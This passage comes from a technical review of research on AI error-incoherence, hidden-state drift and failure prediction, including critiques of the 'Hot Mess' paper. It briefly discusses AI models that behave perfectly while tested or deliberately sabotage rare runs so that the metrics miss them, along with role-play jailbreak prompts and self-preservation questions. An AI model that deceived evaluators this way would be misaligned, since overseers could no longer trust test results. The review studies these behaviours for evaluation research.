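The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All write out their reasoning before answering.

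| Task | Samples | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge) | 30 per question: 3 for each of 10 sets of examples | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software faults to fix) | 30 runs per fault | Passing every unit test |
| Model-Written Evals, multiple choice (questions about self-preservation and similar topics) | 30 per question | The option labelled as aligned |
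| Model-Written Evals, open-ended | 30 per question | None |

The Qwen3 models answered GPQA and MMLU questions by choosing a letter. For the main results on the other models, Hägele and colleagues asked for a probability for each option so that the models could express uncertainty.

To check whether 30 samples were enough, they drew 100 from o3-mini on GPQA and recomputed the estimates from subsets of different sizes. The averages over all questions settled at around 30 samples. Estimates for single questions did not necessarily settle, because more samples can always include a rare answer.

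### What the experiments found

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and computed error-incoherence for each group. The increase appeared on GPQA and, with length counted in actions, for software faults. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same level of error-incoherence and almost the same increase with length, even though the larger ones got more questions right.

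The results from the multiple-choice safety questions don't fully support the paper's claim that the pattern holds "across all tasks". Hägele and colleagues left question sets that showed no noticeable trend out of the fuller results.

Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. On SWE-bench, splitting by number of actions gave the same result.

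How error-incoherence changes with model size depends on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, though they call this trend noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly, so its share of the error increased. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 family didn't.

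Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. These models always chose their most probable token, so the variance must come from the different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it measures disagreement between repeated runs of the same task.

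Finally, they averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same GPQA question. With 320 samples per question, they could compare ten separate ensembles of up to 32 answers each. Under the Brier version, variance was inversely proportional to ensemble size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.2, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can't use this method for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because it can't repeat them and average the results.

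### Open-ended safety questions

Hägele and colleagues also removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely. They discarded the reasoning, embedded each final answer with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and computed the embedding variance V of the 30 samples. V rose with the length of reasoning, with a few exceptions.

The figure isn't error-incoherence, because without a target there is no bias and no total error to divide by. Suppose someone did supply a target answer with the embedding t. The average squared distance of the answers from it would be

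V + ‖m − t‖²

where m is the mean embedding of the answers. If V is 0.1 and the mean coincides with the target, variance makes up all of the error. If the mean's squared distance from the target is 0.9, variance makes up a tenth of it. V is the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of error dominates.

A positive V also doesn't mean that the model made an error. If a model declines to resist a shutdown in 30 differently worded answers, V is positive even though none of the answers is a failure. Hägele and colleagues call this analysis an initial exploration and say that bias isn't well defined in it.

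They describe no control for answer length. Questions that lead to long reasoning may also lead to answers that are longer or vary more in length. Longer answers have more room for optional examples and caveats, which could raise V, but an encoder that averages over tokens may also smooth out small differences in long texts, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Comparing answers of similar length would help. Grouping answers by the position they take, as Graham and colleagues do, would show whether the models contradicted themselves or just phrased things differently, though ambiguity and indifference could still explain some of the contradictions.

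### A ratio that ignores the size of the error

Error-incoherence depends on the composition of a model's error, not the amount of error. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it scores close to 1 even though it rarely fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

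The ratio can therefore rise while both kinds of error fall:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

In this invented comparison, the larger model is more accurate and more consistent, yet its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

In the revised blog post accompanying the paper, Hägele and colleagues reply that this separation is intentional, because they want to know what errors look like rather than how often they occur. One of them also argued on the forum that RobertM's hypothetical model would be relatively reassuring, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

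This defense of the definition is fair, but someone deciding whether to use a system also needs to know how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. A report of the ratio should therefore also give bias and variance separately, as several of the paper's graphs do.

### A model that is right eight times in nine

Graham and colleagues raise a more technical objection in a re-analysis of the paper's results. When a model answers with a single letter, that letter has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. Because −ln 0 is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add δ = 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale. A wrong answer then has an error of about L = −ln δ ≈ 27.6.

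Let p_g be the share of samples that give the correct answer and p_m the share that give the model's most common answer. Graham and colleagues derive these approximations:

error ≈ (1 − p_g) L

bias² ≈ (p_m − p_g) L

variance ≈ (1 − p_m) L

A geometric mean falls steeply with each sample that gives an option a probability near zero. Suppose each sample gives probability δ, about 10⁻¹², to the option it didn't choose. If eight samples out of nine choose A and one chooses B, A's geometric mean is δ^(1/9), or about 0.046, while B's is δ^(8/9), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. After rescaling, the averaged distribution gives almost all the probability to A, the most common answer.

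Suppose A is correct. Then p_g and p_m are both 8/9, so

error ≈ L/9, bias² ≈ 0, variance ≈ L/9

and the error-incoherence is 1.000. If B is correct instead, p_g is 1/9 and p_m is still 8/9, so

error ≈ 8L/9, bias² ≈ 7L/9, variance ≈ L/9

and the error-incoherence is 1/8 = 0.125. The answers vary equally in both cases, and only the correct option has changed.

Graham and colleagues ran the original code on four invented sets of answers to a three-option question. The last column below shows the results of the Brier formula for the same answers.

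| Correct | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | KL version | Brier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

The Brier version places the two scattered sets of answers in the middle, which seems more sensible, but it keeps the contrast between the first two rows. When a model gives only two different answers, the correct one with frequency p, the Brier variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is therefore p, the model's accuracy on that question.

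On SWE-bench, if a model's code passes a single unit test with frequency p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is again p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is an average of pass rates that gives more weight to tests that fail more often.

The definition makes sense when a model usually gives the right answer, because its errors are then inconsistent with its usual behavior. But a score of 1.000 describes only those errors, and most people would call the model itself fairly consistent.

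The more serious problem concerns trends with model size. By the closed forms, the ratio for a set of questions is roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Here are two invented models that each answer ten questions ten times:

| | Five hard questions | Five easier questions | Departures | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
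| Small model | Same wrong answer every time | Right 6 times in 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.29 |
| Large model | Right 8 times in 10 | Right every time | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The large model departs from its usual answer half as often as the small one, but its incoherence is more than three times as high. On some questions the small model gives the same wrong answer every time, which adds to its total error but not to its variance. The large model answers those questions correctly, so variance makes up a larger share of its error.

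### Other measures on the same answers

Graham and colleagues then measured consistency in four other ways:

- **Answer entropy** is higher when a model divides its samples among more answers.
- **Self-disagreement** is how often two samples of the same question differ.
- **Flip rate** is how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer.
- **Lapse rate** is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

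They applied these four measures to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of MMLU. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, while error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The four measures also fell on GPQA, on both the full set and its hardest fifth.

These results are consistent with the decomposition, because a model can vary less overall while variance makes up more of its remaining error. But they contradict the natural reading of the claim that larger models are "more incoherent", which is that they give less consistent answers. The first three measures also improve if a model becomes more consistently wrong. The lapse rate, which fell too, doesn't have this problem in the same way.

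Hägele and colleagues published their replies before this re-analysis. Their finding that the KL and Brier versions give similar trends partly answers the re-analysis, because it suggests that the tiny number δ doesn't cause the trends. But the Brier ratio also tends to rise with accuracy, so it can't show whether larger models' errors changed in character or the models stopped making consistent errors.

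The finding on reasoning length holds up better. The incoherence ratio tends to rise with accuracy, and accuracy falls as questions require more reasoning, so the ratio should fall too. It rises instead, which suggests that the increase has another cause.

### Whether longer reasoning causes inconsistency

The questions themselves may cause longer samples to disagree more. Short arguments may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while long arguments can lead to more of them. If so, the disagreement would come from the range of answers the question allows, not from the model losing track as it reasons.

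The split at the median length doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and is correct in three of the 15 shorter samples and three of the 15 longer ones, so accuracy is 20% in both halves. The 12 wrong answers in the shorter half are all B, while those in the longer half are seven Bs and five Cs. By the closed forms, error-incoherence is 3/12 = 0.25 in the shorter half and 8/12 = 0.67 in the longer half. This would happen if B had a short justification and C only a long one.

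Uncertainty may also make samples longer. A sample that switches between two options will tend to be longer and could end with either, even if extra reasoning has no effect on consistency.

Hägele and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning directly, by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that encourages a model to think for longer. Accuracy on GPQA rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The change in incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long samples, and mostly in the opposite direction. The test is imperfect because the developers don't publish how these budgets work, but it is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes errors less consistent.

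They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a possible sign that it was correcting itself. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive relation on MMLU, so it didn't explain the effect.

Length can still serve as a warning sign. If a model's longer answers are less consistent, an unusually long answer is a good reason to sample again, whatever the cause.

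### Predictions about future AI

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects that the experiments can't support this. In the experiment with small transformers, for example, the smaller models had high bias because they couldn't follow the algorithm, not because they were inclined to do something else. Bias on a science question likewise usually reflects a misunderstanding, which provides little evidence about a model's goals.

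RobertM also argues that the results on size are mixed and tend to go against the paper's emphasis. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. One author replied that two of the three settings, the small transformers and a survey of opinions about intelligence and coherence, showed a robust increase. But the third setting, where the results were mixed, is the only one that measures the behavior of ordinary language models.

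Another objection, from RobertM, is that the paper largely assumes models don't hide their intentions. The author replied that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That holds only if the deception shows up in the test. A model that behaves perfectly while being tested has neither bias nor variance. A model that deliberately sabotages one run in a hundred is usually correct, so the closed forms count all its error as variance and give it the same score as a model that fails by accident.

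The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, meaning their state changes step by step, and systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all dynamical systems. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training produces those anyway. The author accepted this and said that every useful property takes work. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect consistent goals to be harder to train than other properties.

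### Three meanings of incoherence

Much of the dispute comes from the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used for its ratio. In a reply below RobertM's post, one of the authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the subject. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single transcript resemble one another. *From drift to hot mess*, a later forum post, likewise says that people misunderstood each other because one word had too many meanings.

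Later versions of the paper and blog post use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The revised blog post also describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original said "evidence". But the paper's abstract still says that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings, which readers could easily take to mean that they behave less consistently overall.

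At least three properties go by the name:

| Meaning | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across samples | Separate answers to the same prompt | A model recommends surgery in one run and advises against it in the next |
| Contradiction within one transcript | Statements or actions in a single run | A report says that costs rose and later relies on their having fallen |
| Failure to pursue one goal | What actions achieve over time and across situations | An agent saves money for a purchase, then spends it on something unrelated |

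A model can have any of these properties without the others. If it picks a side at random and then argues for it consistently, its samples disagree but no transcript contradicts itself. If it writes the same self-contradictory report every time, its samples agree. If the train and the bus are equally cheap, an agent that books the cheapest journey may choose the train on one run and the bus on another, taking different actions in pursuit of the same goal.

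Error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from disagreement across samples. The blog post, however, illustrates the danger with a distraction within a single run, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If the AI turned to poetry at the same point in every run, the decomposition would count the meltdown as bias.

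The idea of coherence behind the paper was closer to the pursuit of one goal. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reported a small survey, which the later paper includes. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

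The survey asked how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behavior, whether its goals were consistent, and whether its behavior undermined itself. A person with many compatible interests could score low for coherence on the first question and high on the other two. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post objected to counting a thermostat as highly coherent, because simple reactions look like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of circumstances. For example, a thermostat beside an open window will keep the heating on while the heat escapes outside.

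Testing whether an agent pursues one goal therefore requires changing its circumstances and checking whether its actions still serve that goal. Thirty answers to one question can't show this, even if they agree closely.

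## Change in a model's internal representations

Spread and error-incoherence describe finished answers. Researchers who can run a model on their own hardware can also record its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, and measure how they change. Jaca and colleagues did this by comparing pairs of runs at the last layer.

| | Text embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
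| Which model produces it | Usually a separate encoder | The model under study |
| How many per reply | One | One for each token at each layer |
| What training rewards | Placing texts with similar meanings close together | Predicting the next token |
| When it is available | Once the text exists | While the model reads and writes |

A 200-token reply from a model with 80 layers has 16,000 hidden states, so researchers have to choose a layer and a token or average over many. Language models aren't trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby hidden states. The last states of "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" may be close because "Paris" comes next in both, although the texts mean different things.

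Distances between layers are small partly because of how the network works. Each layer ℓ adds an update f to the state h that it receives:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

If a layer adds an update of length 3 at right angles to a state of length 10, the cosine similarity between the states before and after is 10/√109 ≈ 0.96. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found similarities above 95% between some neighboring layers and classified those layers as idle. But a small update can change the next word if it lies in a direction that matters for the prediction.

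Much of the movement across layers also depends little on the particular text. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each piece through the 24 layers of a GPT-2 model. The pieces had different meanings and endings, but their paths clustered tightly around a common path. A study of how one input differs from others should therefore subtract the average path first.

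The baseline similarity between unrelated texts also varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last hidden states of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

### A few dimensions can dominate

Dimension i contributes this much to the cosine similarity of two hidden states u and v:

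uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They tested four language models with 768 dimensions each, and also older word vectors such as Word2Vec.

| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
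| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% |

In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two tokens both have exactly 180 in the large dimension, it contributes 32,400 to each vector's squared length, and the other dimensions together contribute only about 460. The tokens' cosine similarity is then about 0.99 if their other values are unrelated and still 0.97 if those values are exactly opposite.

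These large dimensions vary, so they can affect which pairs are closest, whereas a constant dimension would only raise every similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one from BERT's layer 11, similarities based on the remaining 767 explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities.

The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity often have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions barely changed them. In all four models tested, the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops, to the first token of the input, or to both. A researcher who compares the last tokens of two replies could therefore find a large distance just because one reply ends in a full stop and the other in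 a bracket.

The simplest remedy is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Standardization brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant dimensions still varied far more than the rest.

Some newer models have the same problem, and others have a much milder version. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. Very large values often occur at the first token, and in Qwen3-4B the hidden state containing them points in almost the same direction whatever the input, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

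A single token can distort an average of hidden states. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged hidden states over all tokens and found similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, until it left out the first token. The Goal Drift Index's semantic component also averages hidden states, so it could understate change for the same reason.

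### Distance and direction

Even after standardization, a distance between hidden states combines every kind of change, whereas a projection measures change along one chosen direction. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the projection of a state h onto v is the dot product h · v.

Suppose v = (1, 0) represents formality. A state that moves from (4, 0) to (4, 3) travels a distance of 3, but its projection onto v stays at 4, so its formality hasn't changed. A state that moves from (4, 0) to (2, 0) travels a distance of only 2 but loses half its formality. The projection is easier to interpret than the distance if v really does represent formality, but like similarity to a goal, it misses every change at right angles to v.

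### Speed and curvature across layers

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) tested whether undirected movement through the layers can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The right-hand column below shows the paper's main measures for an invented state to which one layer adds (3, 0) and the next adds (0, 4).

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
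| Speed | Length of the update, ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖ | 3, then 4 |
| Acceleration | Change in speed | 1 |
| Directional curvature | Cosine between consecutive updates | 0 |
| Kinematic curvature | Length of the change in the update, divided by speed squared | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Arc length | Sum of the speeds | 7 |

The names of both curvatures are somewhat misleading. Directional curvature is 1 for a straight path and falls as the path bends, although the paper describes higher values as more abrupt turns. Kinematic curvature is above zero for a straight path that speeds up. For example, it is 3/36, or about 0.08, for the updates (3, 0) and (6, 0).

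Damirchi and colleagues tested the measures on multiple-choice questions. They joined each possible answer to its question, ran the model on the result and recorded the hidden states. They then looked for rules based on the measures that would pick out the correct answer. They used the known answers to find these rules, which made it easier for the measures to do well.

Speed did best, and on Llama 3.1 8B it beat the model's own accuracy on some benchmarks, but not consistently. On Qwen2.5-14B, the measures mostly did better than guessing. Damirchi and colleagues write in the main text that none came close to the model's own accuracy there, but in an appendix caption that speed exceeded it. They conclude that fixed rules don't generalize, and that these measures are insufficient because they reduce each update to a single number and lose its direction in the full space.

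A small neural network took the whole sequence of update vectors as input. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the middle layer.

One result in that average looks suspicious. The network trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, while the network trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the advantage over the linear probe falls from 8.8 percentage points to 4.2. It also isn't clear that the updates are the best input. When the same kind of network used the hidden states themselves as input, it did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%) but worse after training on another benchmark, OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%).

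Whether length or angle is the better measure also depends on the model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) built a score for correctness from the size of hidden-state movements across tokens and layers. On Qwen3 reasoning models, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the score much worse, sometimes worse than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, the cosine versions could match or beat the original.

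### Reasoning without words

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of words, so they produce no text to embed until the final answer. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models, one trained with CODI and the other with COCONUT. Both were versions of GPT-2 small and took six hidden steps on each of 8,792 school mathematics problems.

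The paper measures the Euclidean length of each step and the cosine between consecutive steps. It does not treat either as a sign of quality, because a model can settle on a wrong answer and good reasoning can involve revising an idea or exploring several.

The paper is not always this cautious. Its discussion says that shorter, simpler paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers under both methods. In the paper's linear projections, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly overlap.

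It also estimates sensitivity to small changes from a single run, using the logarithm of the ratio between consecutive step lengths:

λ(t) = ln (‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖ / ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖)

Here z_t is the hidden state at step t. The measure shows whether steps are growing or shrinking, not whether nearby runs separate. For example, Run A in the invented loop took steps of 10°, 20° and 0°, which would suggest complete convergence although the run is unstable.

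Duraipandian and colleagues also tested sensitivity directly by adding noise to the input and running the models again. At the two lower noise levels, the paths diverged more on problems the models got wrong. This is better evidence of instability, but it comes from very small models, and the problems included the benchmark's training set, on which the models had probably been trained.

### The Assistant Axis

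Projection requires a direction, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find and test one for measuring how far a chatbot has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The models studied were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

First they listed 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, which gave 1,200 replies. A second model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. Lu and colleagues kept the replies that did so and averaged their hidden states over all tokens at a middle layer, which gave a vector for the role. They also averaged the model's replies to the same questions in its normal character. The axis is the difference between the two:

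axis = average normal state − average of the role vectors

They had also searched for the main directions in which the role vectors differ, without specifying where the assistant should be. The most important one had theatrical and fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. Its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. This suggests that the contrast between the assistant and other characters is prominent in the models and not just a product of the subtraction.

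The main directions along which roles differ explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects content, syntax and the like. A distance measured across the whole hidden state would include all of this variation, so a change of topic could hide a shift in the model's character.

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their normal character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and with three different simulated users.

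Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, so the movement may not be drift in the sense of a gradual accumulation. Embeddings of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. A steady decline could therefore come from users whose messages become steadily more emotional, and it might reverse when the subject changes. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a criminal information broker and returned to its normal range after several ordinary requests for explanations.

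The strongest evidence for the axis comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the axis to the hidden states while the model writes. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human or other identity, and strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a character who would help with something harmful.

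Lu and colleagues also tried changing the state only when its projection fell below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Applying the formula to Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The reduction may be smaller in other settings, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ after comparing many combinations on these tests.

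These experiments show that the axis affects the model's character, but a model with a low projection isn't necessarily misbehaving. In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The first reply's distance from the assistant end correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

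### Similarity between runs of an agent

Hidden states can also show whether repeated runs are becoming alike before they finish. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA ten times each. The benchmark requires combining facts from several documents. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and received the result. Mehta and Datta took the hidden state at the last token the agent wrote in step 4 and averaged the cosine similarity of these states over all pairs of runs.

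They compared this with how much the total number of steps varied between runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps score 0.04, while runs of 5 and 25 steps score 0.67. The number of steps varied less on questions with more similar hidden states, with a correlation of −0.35 at layer 40. The correlation was −0.57 on the easier questions and close to zero (−0.02) on the harder ones.

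Mehta and Datta's headline result is an AUROC of 0.97 for a classifier that used step-4 hidden states to separate stable questions from variable ones. That test included only the most stable and most variable fifths of the questions. When they divided all the questions at the median, the same classifier scored 0.73, and one using only the similarity at layer 40 scored 0.55, close to chance. The best classifier on this test used a compressed version of the hidden states and scored 0.85. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the similarity-based classifiers scored much higher, at 0.86 to 0.88.

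The average of 0.97 also required ten partial runs of each question. With three runs, the average was 0.81, apparently still excluding the middle 60% of questions.

The comparison with simpler predictors is hard to interpret. The number of documents in the agent's context had an AUROC of 0.06 to 0.08, which Mehta and Datta describe as a strong inverse association. But the correlation between document count and variability was only 0.04, and the testing method could have produced the low AUROC by itself. They trained the classifier on all the questions but one, tested it on that one and repeated this for every question. A classifier with no useful information predicts the share of stable questions in its training data. With 47 stable and 47 variable questions, that share is 46/93 when the test question is stable and 47/93 when it is variable. Every stable question would therefore get a lower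 score than every variable one, and the AUROC would be 0.

Similarity between runs doesn't indicate whether their answers are correct. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions on which it usually gave the same wrong answer, and the two groups' similarity values overlapped.

The text the agents read explains much of the relationship. Mehta and Datta measured how similar the retrieved passages were across runs, using word counts weighted toward rare words. This similarity predicted variability better than hidden states did (−0.63 against −0.35), and once they controlled for it, hidden states added nothing detectable.

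In another experiment, all the runs of a question shared the same history up to step 3. Some agents then received an instruction to commit to a strategy, some received neutral text of the same length, and some received nothing.

| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
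| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The neutral text made the hidden states more similar without making the runs more consistent, so shared wording alone can raise similarity. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text, but the reduction compared with no added text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't improve.

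### What internal measures add to text embeddings

One advantage of internal representations is that they can be used to predict a model's behavior before it finishes writing. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the state at the last token of the prompt to predict which instructions will bring out a trained behavior. That state also reflects the question, so the study averages over many questions and measures behavior on different ones. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues predicted partway through a mathematics solution whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and separated late, so very early prediction may not be possible.

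Changing a model's hidden state can change what it writes next, so researchers can also test whether a direction influences the behavior it is named after, as Lu and colleagues did. Text embeddings don't allow this test, because changing the embedding of a finished reply has no effect on the model that wrote it.

Internal measures require access to the model's hidden states, which commercial services rarely provide. Researchers also have to choose the layer and find the direction again for each model. In the agent study, the strongest correlation was at layer 8 of 80 in Llama and layer 64 of 80 in Qwen. Because the retrieved text predicted the agents' consistency better than their hidden states did, a study that uses internal measures should also report how well the text alone predicts the same outcome.

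## Whether drift scores predict failures of behaviour

A drift score is useful as a warning only if it predicts failures before they happen, and does so better than simple predictors such as turn number or text length. The failures must also be observed independently of the score.

If the same embeddings define both the drift score and the failure, the two will agree automatically. If the score rises only once the bad answer exists, checking the answer directly would work just as well. And if long conversations fail more often, any score that grows with length will seem to predict failure.

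### Easy tasks, hard tasks and early warnings

A score can also look predictive because it separates hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose an agent fails one of ten runs on an easy task and nine of ten runs on a hard task. Every easy run has a drift score of 0.2, and every hard run has a score of 0.6. The score's AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task, because failed and successful runs of the same task have the same score.

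*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested several existing predictors of agent failure by comparing runs of the same task. Among 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Failures of stronger models were harder to predict, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for Llama 8B and 0.569 for Llama 405B. These predictors were not embedding distances, but the results suggest that early warning signs are weak. A high AUROC for an embedding score is therefore little evidence that the score predicts which runs will fail, unless the AUROC is also high within tasks.

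Predictors may also work on one kind of task and fail on another. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used the entropy of an agent's actions as a predictor. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its steps over many action types. The AUROC ranged from 0.349 to 0.731 across eight datasets and was below 0.5 on three. The paper's text gives 0.611 to 0.731, which omits those three. Entropy fell between the early and late phases in eight of ten datasets, so agents normally narrow their behavior as they work.

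The amount of warning possible depends on how failures develop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the first error usually comes early and that accuracy doesn't recover afterwards, which leaves little time for a warning. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found gradual drift away from the usual sequence of tool calls. One unusual call raised the probability that the next would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The two results are compatible, since an unusual call need not be an error.

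Length isn't always a strong predictor of failure either. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, but the collapses didn't clearly correlate with the model's context filling up.

### Behavior that can serve as the criterion

The failure needs a definition that doesn't depend on embeddings. Researchers have used several:

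| What they observe | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions with known solutions | A wrong answer after a correct one |
| Purchases and holdings | Money in assets that conflict with the goal |
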